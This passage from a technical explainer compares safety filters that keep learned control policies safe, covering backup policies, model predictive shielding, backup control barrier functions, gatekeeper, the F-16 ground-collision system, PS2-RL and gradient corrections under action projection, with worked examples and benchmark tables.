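None of the filters allowed a collision in any run, so the results differ only in whether the car completed its task. With the side open and a two-second horizon, the simplest filter did slightly better than the new one. The new filter solves one problem per step, regardless of the number of candidates. With four candidates and the longer horizon, it took about 80 milliseconds, while filtering the candidates separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds. The car makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, so only the new filter was fast enough on average.

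The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa state that they cannot guarantee recursive feasibility. Their simulation hardly tests this weakness because the car reaches any commanded speed within a tenth of a second, so it can stop within 0.3 metres even from its top speed of 3 m/s. A car with ordinary brakes could still be going too fast to stop in time when its plan ends. Jun and Joa name terminal sets and backup policies as the next step.

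## A robot in a hallway: fixed backup policies compared

Jun and Joa's filter used about 80 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision because it searched for a new plan every time. A designer can avoid the search by choosing one backup policy in advance, such as full braking. The filter then predicts where the learned policy's action would lead and simulates the backup policy from there. It accepts the action if the simulated machine reaches the terminal set without breaking a rule. Simulating N steps takes N evaluations of the model, and there is no nonlinear optimization that could fail to find a solution.

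For the braking car 42 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with full braking as the backup policy, this test gives the same limit as the hand calculation. If the car coasts for one step, the simulated car stops exactly at the wall, so the filter accepts coasting. If the car accelerates at 1 m/s² for one step, the simulated car stops 0.4 metres past the wall, so the filter rejects that action.

### Why recoverable states form a safe set

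A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, breaks no rule for N steps and ends in the terminal set. The set of recoverable states is provably controlled invariant if the model is exact and the backup policy keeps the machine in the terminal set once it gets there.

Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state x, and one step of the backup policy takes it to x′. From x′, the policy brings the machine to the terminal set in N−1 more steps without breaking a rule, and keeps it there in the Nth step. So x′ is also recoverable. Every recoverable state therefore has at least one allowed action that leads to another recoverable state, namely the action the backup policy chooses.

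The same extra step in the terminal set shows why a longer horizon never removes a state.

### Simplex and the F-16

Engineers used this idea before they applied it to neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a complicated primary controller and switches to a simpler backup controller when a violation is imminent. The monitor can use an explicit safe set or simulate the backup controller.

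The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is a Simplex system that uses simulation to decide when to take over. Its only manoeuvre is the roll and 5 g pull-up described earlier. The system predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

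Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not find an activation a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to pull up. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, and the system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling.

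Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system, which the company developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. Both organizations count only successes. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of false alarms, missed detections and flying hours.

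In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two more types of jet. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israeli F-16s.

### Three decision rules

The F-16 system supervises a human pilot above terrain that doesn't move. Researchers have since developed several similar filters for learned policies. They differ in when they let the learned policy act and what they do otherwise.

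Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed the simplest rule. At each step, the filter simulates the learned policy for one step and the backup policy after that. If the simulation shows that the next state is recoverable, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the backup policy does. A machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, because the test ensures this for accepted actions and the proof above ensures it for backup actions. If the simulation takes too long, the filter can stop it and use the backup policy, which is always safe. The learned policy resumes control as soon as its action passes the test, so a robot that has begun to brake need not stop completely.

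Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. The backup policy used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to bring the pole close to upright, then a linear controller to hold it there. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without the filter. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the filter, but all of them were with it. A filter with only the linear controller as its backup was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the terminal set.

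Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain a second method, which adjusts the proposed action instead of replacing it. It uses the simulated backup trajectory to define a barrier function:

B(x) = min{ smallest ℓ(x_b(t)) for t between 0 and T, ℓ_T(x_b(T)) }.

Here x_b(t) is the state that the backup policy reaches from x after t seconds, and T is the horizon. The margin ℓ is positive where the machine satisfies the rule, and ℓ_T is positive inside the terminal set. B is therefore zero or positive exactly in the recoverable states. For the braking car, the smallest value of ℓ is the distance left after a full stop, d − v²/10, which is the barrier derived by hand earlier. With simulation, we can compute such a barrier for machines whose stopping distance has no simple formula.

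The barrier condition limits how fast B may fall. Of the actions that satisfy it, the filter then picks the one closest to the proposal. In practice, the filter applies the condition separately to many points along the simulated trajectory, which is sufficient for safety. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the backup policy never controls the machine in this method. The policy only supplies the constraints for the optimization.

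The method has to calculate how the simulated trajectory would change if the current state changed slightly. The standard version therefore needs smooth dynamics, rules and backup policies, and it is sensitive to how often the simulation records the state. Consider a spacecraft that drifts towards an obstacle at 1.4 m/s, with a backup policy that thrusts backwards at 1 m/s². It travels 0.98 metres before it reverses. A filter that records the position once a second finds a furthest point of 0.9 metres, which is close, but it calculates that this point moves by 1 metre for each additional 1 m/s of speed, when the correct figure is 1.4 metres. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) identified this error and reduced it by fitting a smooth curve through the samples. Sampling also affects the simpler filters, since a trajectory can break a rule between two recorded points.

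The third method is gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) tested in a simulated firefighting mission and on a real quadrotor that detected obstacles as it flew. The filter considers plans that follow the learned policy for a time T_S and the backup policy after that. A plan is valid if it breaks no rule and ends in the terminal set. The filter looks for the longest T_S, up to a search horizon T_H, that gives a valid plan. If it finds one above zero, the learned policy acts. Otherwise, the backup policy does. One step later, the rest of an accepted plan is still valid, so the filter always has a plan to follow. Model predictive shielding is the special case in which the filter tries only one value of T_S, the time until the next decision.

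### The hallway

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in April 2026. In their main simulation, a round robot with a radius of 0.5 metres has to reach a goal at the end of a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps along it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears at the left end after each pass. The robot is safe from the obstacle only in the goal region and in a pocket at the side of the hallway, which together form the terminal set.

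A simple controller proposes actions that steer the robot along the centre of the hallway to the goal. The filters treat this controller as they would a learned policy. The backup policy drives the robot to the pocket and waits there, unless the robot is already in the goal region, in which case the policy keeps it near the goal. All three filters simulate the backup policy for 12 seconds, and gatekeeper searches up to 10 seconds ahead.

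Both the barrier-function filter and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass, then left and reached the goal. The table gives averages over five trials and includes results from a highway simulation described below. The last row for each scenario shows a version of gatekeeper that simulates all its plans in parallel.

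| Scenario | Method | Proposed action kept | Average T_S | Goal reached | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | – | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 1.30 ms |
| Highway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | – | yes | 27.90 ms |
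| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper, parallel | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 2.97 ms |

The percentages may overstate how intrusive the barrier method is, because a slight correction counts as much as a complete replacement and the barrier method is the only one of the three that makes slight corrections. Its failure to reach the goal is clearer evidence that it is conservative.

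### Judging a policy by its backup

Kim and colleagues trace the difference to what they call "safety evaluation on backup". The two more conservative filters check whether the backup policy would succeed now or one step from now, not whether the proposed controller would stay safe if it carried on. In the hallway, a robot that has gone far enough past the pocket can no longer get back before the next pass. It may still have time to reach the goal, but the backup policy would turn it around.

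A car at a railway crossing has the same problem. Suppose it approaches at 20 m/s, the next train is ten seconds away, and the learned policy would drive across. The car blocks the tracks while its front is between 0 and 6 metres past the near edge of the crossing. The backup policy is again full braking, which stops the car in 40 metres, and the terminal set consists of the states in which the car is stationary and clear of the tracks.

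When the car is 41 metres from the crossing, braking still stops it 1 metre short. If it drives on for 0.1 seconds and then brakes, it stops on the tracks, so model predictive shielding rejects the action and brakes. The stopped car can then never cross, because every attempt begins with a step after which braking would leave it on the tracks. gatekeeper also checks plans that drive for longer before braking. After 0.4 seconds the car is 33 metres from the crossing, and braking from there stops it 1 metre beyond the tracks, several seconds before the train arrives, so the plan is valid and the car drives on.

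But braking during the first 0.3 seconds of that stretch would leave the car on the tracks. gatekeeper thus lets the machine leave the recoverable set for a while if it predicts that the learned policy will bring the machine back. The other two filters keep the machine in recoverable states, so it can switch to the backup policy at any time.

### The highway

The highway simulation models a more realistic machine, a car with eight state variables and nonlinear tyre forces, on a straight five-lane road. The proposed controller follows its lane at 10 m/s. That lane is clear, but another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup policy would change to an empty lane further over.

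With gatekeeper, the car stayed in its lane throughout. The other two filters triggered unnecessary lane changes because the manoeuvre they were checking led past the other vehicle. The car reached its goal in every case, so the filters' conservatism was less of a hindrance here than in the hallway.

Computing times also depend on the situation. Model predictive shielding is fast because it simulates only one plan per decision. The original gatekeeper tries the longest plan first, then shorter ones until it finds a valid plan. On the highway, the average T_S equalled the full search horizon of 6 seconds, so the longest plan was always valid and the search ended immediately. In the hallway, the search checked many plans, which took about eight times as long as checking one. Checking the plans in parallel removed the difference. All the filters were fast enough for the simulated machines, which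 made a new decision every 100 milliseconds in the hallway and every 50 milliseconds on the highway.

Five trials per scenario are too few to estimate how often any of the methods fails. The trials differed only in the robot's or car's starting conditions, and the results include no measure of spread. Dimitra Panagou, one of the researchers, also helped develop gatekeeper, and both scenarios contain the kind of situation it was designed for. The scenarios show clearly that the problem exists, but not how common it is in practice.

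### Two inclusion theorems

Kim and colleagues also prove two general results about the states in which each filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. For both, they assume that the filters share the same backup policy, terminal set and backup horizon, and that gatekeeper is making a fresh search.

According to the first theorem, gatekeeper accepts the proposed action in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as the time between decisions is no longer than the search horizon. This is because gatekeeper's search includes the plan that switches to the backup policy after one step, so if that plan is valid, the longest valid T_S is above zero.

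The second theorem, which covers the barrier method, needs the stronger condition that the barrier filter leaves the proposed action unchanged in the given state and in all nearby recoverable states. The machine then stays in the recoverable set for at least a short time if the proposed controller keeps acting. gatekeeper can plan to switch to the backup policy at the end of that time, so it also accepts the action. The theorem doesn't apply at the edge of the region where the barrier filter is inactive, where there may be no such period.

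This second proof lets gatekeeper switch after any time above zero. The implementation tries only whole multiples of the time between decisions, so it may miss a valid plan that switches sooner. The first theorem doesn't have this problem because a single step is one of the times the implementation tries.

Both theorems compare the filters in the same state. They don't prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey, because the filters steer the machine into different states. The evidence that it does comes from the simulations.

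### What a longer search does not fix

A poor backup policy makes all three filters conservative. If the braking car's backup policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so every filter treats the car as unrecoverable at 42 metres. Searching further ahead helps only if the learned policy itself leads to a recoverable state, as it does when the car drives on at the railway crossing but never when it drives on towards a wall.

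With a good backup policy, the loss can be small. Chen and colleagues compared the recoverable set with sets computed by other methods, including Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and found it close to the maximal safe set in many practical problems. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) derive bounds on how far gatekeeper's trajectory can be from the best one and examine how the choice of backup policy and terminal set affects this.

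Several methods published in 2026 try to enlarge the recoverable set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* computes a larger terminal set and a matching backup policy. *SafeSpace* combines the safe sets obtained from backup control barrier functions, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* enlarges the set while the machine is running. An older solution is to prepare several manoeuvres and accept an action if at least one would still work. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Air Force's system for avoiding midair collisions checks nine manoeuvres.

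Model error is a separate problem that affects every simulation. Small errors grow along a simulated trajectory, so a long backup manoeuvre is harder to predict than a short one. A plan in gatekeeper also depends on predicting the learned policy's actions. If the car at the railway crossing lost power 0.1 seconds after the filter accepted the plan, it might not clear the tracks, and it would be too late to brake before reaching them. With model predictive shielding, the car could still stop before the tracks.

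A filter can allow for errors of limited size. Agrawal and colleagues designed gatekeeper for bounded disturbances and for surroundings that the machine only partly knows. Knoedler and colleagues treat the model error as a disturbance and estimate the backup policy's worst result by simulating it under sampled disturbances. In tests on a real quadcopter, their filter performed better than a version that ignored the error. It needs no terminal set, but the proof then requires a horizon long enough to include the most dangerous moment of the backup manoeuvre. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an estimator for the error, and *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lets the filter adapt to it.

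The search horizon can also be too short. Suppose the car has stopped with its front at the edge of the railway crossing, and the learned policy would accelerate at 3 m/s². If the car brakes before it has accelerated for about 1.6 seconds, it will stop on the crossing instead of past it. If gatekeeper searches only one second ahead, it finds no valid plan, and the car waits at the tracks as it would with model predictive shielding. A longer horizon lets the car cross, but the filter then has to simulate more plans and rely on predictions further into the future.

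## A quadrotor flying loops: learning the backup policy

A filter that relies on a backup policy can only allow states from which that policy can recover. Engineers usually design the policy by hand, often as a simple controller that works well near a resting state and poorly elsewhere. A quadrotor that is upside down just below a ceiling may be able to recover by cutting its thrust, rolling upright and levelling off. If the backup policy can't fly that manoeuvre, the filter has to treat the state as unsafe and keep the learned policy away from it.

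Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy by reinforcement learning instead. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a neural network to bring the machine to a terminal set, then trains a second network to do the task under a filter that relies on the first network.

### Why the network needs no proof

The proof that recoverable states form a safe set requires only that the backup policy keep the machine in the terminal set once it is there. In PS2-RL, a conventional controller does this, and the network acts only outside the terminal set. Nobody has to verify the network, because the filter simulates it from the current state before relying on it. If the network fails in the simulation, the state doesn't count as recoverable.

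Suppose the braking car's backup policy starts as an untrained network that always accelerates, and the terminal set consists of the states in which the car has stopped before the wall. If the car started moving, this network would never stop it, so the filter keeps the car parked. After some training, the network may brake at 2.5 m/s², and the car can then drive at 20 m/s until it is 80 metres from the wall. Once the network brakes at 5 m/s², the car can keep that speed until it is 40 metres away. The car is safe throughout training, which only changes how much of the road it can use.

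### The terminal set and its controller

The terminal set does need a proof, but it can be small. Yun and colleagues start from an equilibrium, such as a level hover, near which the dynamics are almost linear. They compute a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. It has the form

u = u* − K(x − x*),

where x* and u* are the state and action at the equilibrium and K is a fixed matrix. The terminal set is the ellipsoid

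(x − x*)ᵀ P (x − x*) ≤ c,

with a matrix P for which the left side shrinks over time under the linearized dynamics.

The constant c must be small enough that the left side also shrinks under the true, nonlinear dynamics, the ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set, and the controller never commands more than the hardware can deliver. Yun and colleagues use c = 8 for the quadrotor. The hardware would allow c up to about 12.4, and the ellipsoid reaches up to 2.49 metres, below the ceiling at 3 metres. They prove that a small enough c exists to meet the condition on the nonlinear dynamics, but the proof doesn't give its size.

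### Rewarding a quick and safe arrival

The network outside the terminal set learns from a value that depends only on whether and when it arrives. If the machine reaches the terminal set after N steps without breaking a rule, the value is βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1. Otherwise it is zero. This gives a recursion that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use:

Q(x, u) = 1 if x is in the terminal set,

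Q(x, u) = 0 if x breaks a rule,

Q(x, u) = β Q(x′, π(x′)) otherwise,

where x′ is the next state and π is the network. A car at 2 m/s that brakes fully stops in four steps, which is worth 0.72 with β = 0.92. Braking half as hard takes eight steps and is worth 0.51, and hitting the wall is worth nothing.

The backup policy needs to reach the terminal set quickly because the filter simulates it only up to a fixed horizon. A policy that always arrives as quickly as possible recovers from every state from which any policy could arrive in time. A perfectly trained network would therefore give the largest recoverable set for that horizon, though real training only comes close to this. Because the network receives no reward until it reaches the terminal set, Yun and colleagues start training from states near that set and move the starting states outwards as the success rate rises.

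### A filter as the last layer of the policy

In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed, and PS2-RL applies the condition of a backup control barrier function along the policy's simulated trajectory. This gives one linear inequality on the action for each rule at each simulated point, one for the terminal set, and two for the limits of each motor command. The quadrotor has one rule, 101 simulated points and four motor commands, which makes 110 inequalities. A quadratic program then finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

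PS2-RL makes this program the last layer of the task network. The solver also computes how the corrected action would change if the proposal changed slightly, so the learning algorithm can adjust the network to improve the actions the machine takes. Yun and colleagues prove that the combined network can approximate any policy that satisfies the inequalities and that the network could approximate without the layer.

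### Keeping a lane and flying a loop

The first test uses a simulated vehicle with three state variables: its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed and its heading. The vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The reference path swings 2.5 metres to either side, so a good policy has to go close to the 1.8-metre limit without crossing it.

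Yun and colleagues tested the backup policies starting from about 4.9 million points spread evenly over the constraint set, at speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. Within one second, a hand-designed controller recovered from 23% of them and the learned policy from 33%. The learned policy failed on about 1% of the points from which the hand-designed controller had recovered. For many of the remaining points, recovery is probably impossible or takes more than a second. With a three-second horizon, a newly trained policy covered 98% of the maximal safe set at 5 m/s, the only speed at which they compared it with a Hamilton–Jacobi computation.

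The second test is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that must fly a vertical loop with a 1.5-metre radius while flipping through 360 degrees. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, half a metre above the ceiling. Ten variables are too many for a grid, so Yun and colleagues sampled 3,584 states around the flight paths of a policy trained without safety rules. The hand-designed backup recovered from 60% of them and the learned one from 84%. For states within 25 centimetres of the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining states any policy could recover from.

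The experiments compared PS2-RL with several alternatives. Three combine soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a small penalty for violations, a large one or a Lagrangian multiplier. CBF-RL filters actions with a barrier function that doesn't use a backup policy. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The reward is the negative of a weighted tracking error, and the table gives the position part of that error, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

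| Method | Lane: error | Lane: safe episodes | Loop: error | Loop: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
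| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in the backup policy, so they show the benefit of the larger safe set most directly. It cut the position error by 45% in the lane and by 56% in the loop. The speed error in the lane rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, but this is a good trade-off under the reward, which weights squared sideways error about 19 times as heavily as squared speed error.

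The methods differ less clearly on safety. SAC with a large penalty had no violations in the lane and exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres in the loop, though it has no safety guarantee. PS2-RL followed the reference about twice as closely. Yun and colleagues attribute model predictive shielding's failures to rapid switching near the edge of the lane. Bastani's proof rules out such failures when the model is exact and the car starts where the shield's recovery policy succeeds, so either some test episodes started elsewhere or the implementation departs from the proof.

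The last layer, not the task network, keeps the quadrotor safe. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from their best trained policy, the quadrotor hit the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, the quadrotor stayed safe but flew less accurately. Training through the layer reduced the position error by 45%.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee covers only machines that start in a recoverable state, and in the experiments Yun and colleagues accepted a starting state only if the backup policy succeeded from it. The theory also requires that the equations of motion are known, that they contain no random disturbances, and that the action enters them linearly. A simulator that supplies derivatives could replace the equations, but the inequalities would then be approximate and need extra margins. Yun and colleagues have not tested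 the method on a real machine, where wind and motor lag would make the real backup trajectory differ from the simulated one.

The filter also checks the simulated trajectory at only a finite number of points. At 4.5 m/s and 50 points a second, the quadrotor moves 9 centimetres between points. The theorem also covers the trajectory between these points if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller acts fast enough.

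Training the quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes on one graphics card, and training its task policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds. When the quadrotor had to avoid two walls as well as the ceiling, the number of inequalities rose from 110 to 312 and the decision time rose to 0.82 milliseconds, and the quadrotor remained safe in every episode. The computation needed to work out how the simulated trajectory depends on the current state grows with the cube of the number of state variables, while the computation needed for a grid grows exponentially.

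### Learning a backup without violations

PS2-RL trains its backup policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) let the backup policy learn while the task policy is running. Their algorithm, the reinforcement learning backup shield (RLBUS), starts with several hand-made backup policies, each with its own terminal set, and adds a learned one. A state counts as recoverable if at least one of these policies succeeds from it. An untrained network therefore can't remove any states that the hand-made policies already cover, though it adds few or no new ones.

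The filter has to simulate every backup policy at each decision anyway, and RLBUS reuses these trajectories as training data. The data come from the regions that the task policy tries to reach, where a larger safe set is most useful. The reward for a trajectory is roughly its smallest safety margin. RLBUS updates the network only between episodes, so an update can't make a recoverable state unrecoverable while the machine is in it.

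Rabiee and Safari use a margin to account for the gaps between simulated points. The margin is half the time between points, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the state can change and by the most the safety function can change per unit change in the state. For the braking car, with a top speed of 20 m/s and a point every 0.1 seconds, the margin is about 1 metre. Simulating points more frequently reduces the margin but takes longer.

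RLBUS was tested on a simulated pendulum with two hand-made backups, one that balances it upright and one that holds it horizontal. The task was to hold the pendulum at about 46 degrees from upright, outside the recoverable sets of both backups. Plain SAC repeatedly broke the limits on angle and speed during training. Using the two fixed backups prevented violations, but the pendulum couldn't reach its goal. RLBUS also had no violations, and after 100 episodes its safe set had grown to include the goal, so it earned more reward. The result depends on an exact model, as with PS2-RL, and the example has only two state variables.

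### When the check itself is learned

If the model is uncertain, a simulation can no longer show for certain whether the backup will work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022) assumes a learned model with error bounds that hold with high probability. Curi and colleagues train the backup policy against the worst model within those bounds, and the filter uses the same worst case. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers a limited number of steps. They explain that a guarantee over unlimited time is impossible in general when the noise is unbounded, since a large enough disturbance will eventually push the system out of any bounded set.

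Other methods learn the check from experience, without a model. An early example is *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), which deals with controllers for industrial plants. The paper calls a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from there, and critical if some policy can but at least one action would cause damage or lead to a supercritical state. The braking car at 42 metres and 20 m/s is in a critical state, and accelerating would put it in a supercritical one.

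Their test was a simplified gas turbine in which too much fuel causes a "humming" that can damage the machine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level, which lies between 0 and 1, by at most 0.05. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever that level is above 0.5. A reward below −1 counts as damage. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 4, the reward is 2.7, well above the damage limit. But even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the reward falls to 1.1 and then to −2.0, and no other sequence of actions avoids damage at the second step.

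Hans and colleagues use a safety function to recognize such states. For each action, it estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the backup policy took over after it. They fitted this function to data from the exploration itself. They tried two backup policies, a simple given controller and one learned from 324 recorded steps of a teacher. Exploration caused no damage with either, but the controller explored less with the learned backup, because that backup was weaker and the safety function ruled out actions unnecessarily early. They left open how to estimate the safety function's error, and without such an estimate nobody can tell whether the function will rate a fatal action as safe.

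*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks for the same two parts. A safety critic estimates the probability of a later violation, discounted for each step until it happens. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a learned recovery policy acts instead. Both networks first train on recorded data that includes violations. For a task in which a simulated gripper lifts one block without tipping others, the data contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them with violations.

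Even a perfect critic of this kind can accept a fatal action, because discounting makes late violations count for less, as it does with a cost budget. One version of the block task used a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. A violation certain to happen in seven steps then has a value of 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the task policy may continue. A discount factor closer to 1 gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones if the factor was too high.

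A poor backup network makes the filter too strict if the simulation is exact, while a poor critic can make it either too strict or so lax that the machine can crash. Thananjeyan and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and instead measure the ratio of successes to violations. Their method still produced violations, but its ratio was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation, and three times better in three runs on a surgical robot.

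They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. In the block task it was active in 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed, perhaps because the warning came too late. The share was 27% to 55% when a second arm moved through the workspace. It was zero on the surgical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images, so there the critic had failed to detect the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a human supervisor instead. That would help with the block task but not with the surgical robot.

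A designer can still enforce some rules exactly while estimating others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) uses model-free training to produce a backup policy for robot arms, which takes over from the main policy when the estimated risk of a collision is too high. Both policies can choose only actions that keep the joints within their movement limits, so the arm respects those limits even when the collision estimate is wrong.

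## Learning under a safety filter: does correcting actions harm the policy?

Yun and colleagues' quadrotor flew more accurately when they trained its policy with the safety filter in place than when they added the filter after training. A filter replaces some of the actions a policy has learned, and how much this reduces performance depends largely on whether the learning algorithm accounts for the corrections.

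### The closest safe action and the best one

Suppose a machine has two controls, u₁ and u₂, and that in its present state an action has the expected total cost

Q(u) = (u₁ − 2)² + u₂² + 1.5(u₁ − 2)u₂,

where lower is better. The best action is (2, 0), which costs 0, but only actions with u₁ ≤ 1 are safe. A filter that picks the closest safe action replaces (2, 0) with (1, 0), which costs 1. The best safe action is (1, 0.75), which costs only 0.4375.

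The difference comes from the last term of Q, which lets one control partly make up for the other. When the filter reduces u₁ by 1, the best response is to increase u₂ by 0.75. The filter changes only u₁ because it makes the smallest change that gives a safe action, regardless of Q. Without the last term, Q would depend only on the distance from (2, 0), and the closest safe action would also be the best one.

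Gros and colleagues examine this problem for Q-learning, which estimates Q for every state and action and chooses the action with the lowest estimate. They prove that if the estimate is correct for all safe actions, minimizing it over S(x), the set of actions that leave future safety possible, gives the best safe policy. Minimizing it over all actions and then projecting the chosen action onto S(x) generally does not, except in states where that action is already safe.

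A filtered learner also has no data about unsafe actions, because it tries only safe ones, so its estimate of Q may be lowest at an unsafe action purely by error. Q-learning uses the lowest Q in the next state to estimate the cost of the present action. If that minimum includes unsafe actions, the algorithm assigns the state in the example a value of 0, although every safe action there has a cost of at least 0.4375. Restricting both minimizations to S(x) solves the problem. SARSA, a variant that learns from the next action actually taken, needs no change to its updates because all its actions come from S(x).

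### Corrections to the policy gradient

Many algorithms for continuous controls skip the minimization and adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction that lowers the expected cost. For a deterministic policy π, the usual gradient is

E[∇_θ π(x) ∇_u A(x, u)],

where A is an advantage like the one in CPO, here for the total cost. Its gradient ∇_u A shows how a small change in the action would change the cost. Under a filter, however, a small change in the proposal may not change the executed action at all. Gros and colleagues show that the correct gradient contains an additional matrix M:

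E[∇_θ π(x) M(x) ∇_u A(x, u)],

where u is the executed action and A belongs to the filtered policy. M removes the directions that the filter blocks. In the example, it deletes the u₁ component and keeps the u₂ component. If the constraints fix the action completely, M is zero and the state contributes nothing to the gradient.

Leaving M out can send learning in the wrong direction. Suppose the example is a single-decision task, and the policy has one parameter, θ, and proposes (2 + θ, −θ). At θ = 0, the filter executes (1, 0). Increasing θ raises the proposed u₁ and lowers the proposed u₂. The filter undoes only the change in u₁, so the cost goes up. The correct gradient is +1.5, but the gradient without M is −0.5 because it counts the change in u₁ as reducing the cost. An algorithm that follows this gradient increases θ to 1, where the executed action, (1, −1), costs 3.5. With M, the algorithm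 lowers θ to −0.75 and reaches the best safe action.

A stochastic policy draws its proposal u_s from a probability distribution π_θ, and the filter turns the proposal into an executed action u. Here the usual gradient uses the score, ∇_θ log π_θ, which shows how to change θ to make an action more likely. The executed actions have no ordinary probability density, because many proposals end up at the same point on the edge of the safe action set. If the proposed u₁ follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, about 84% of the executed actions have a u₁ of exactly 1. The correct gradient is

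E[∇_θ log π_θ(u_s | x) A(x, u)].

The score is computed for the proposed action, and the advantage for the executed action under the filtered policy. To prove this, Gros and colleagues replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The approximation multiplies the probability density by a factor that does not depend on θ, so the factor drops out of the score. The result still holds as the approximation approaches the true projection.

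A simulation with a predictive filter illustrates the stochastic rule. The state is a pair of numbers. At each step, the system rotates the state by 20 degrees, then adds the action and a random disturbance of length at most 0.1. The state must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, and it starts on that boundary. The filter plans with N = 10 and a deliberately simple model, which rotates the state by 25 degrees and enlarges it by 10%. The learner adjusts the gains and target values of a linear controller while the filter corrects its actions.

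The simulation shows how to combine the rule with a predictive filter, but it includes no run with an uncorrected gradient, so it does not measure how much the bias would harm the policy. Gros and colleagues expect the loss from ignoring the projection to depend on the problem, but they do not investigate its size. The simulation is also not strong evidence about safety, because the margins in the plan cover the random disturbance but not the model's error, which reaches about 0.14 at the edge of the disc.

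### The filter as part of the environment

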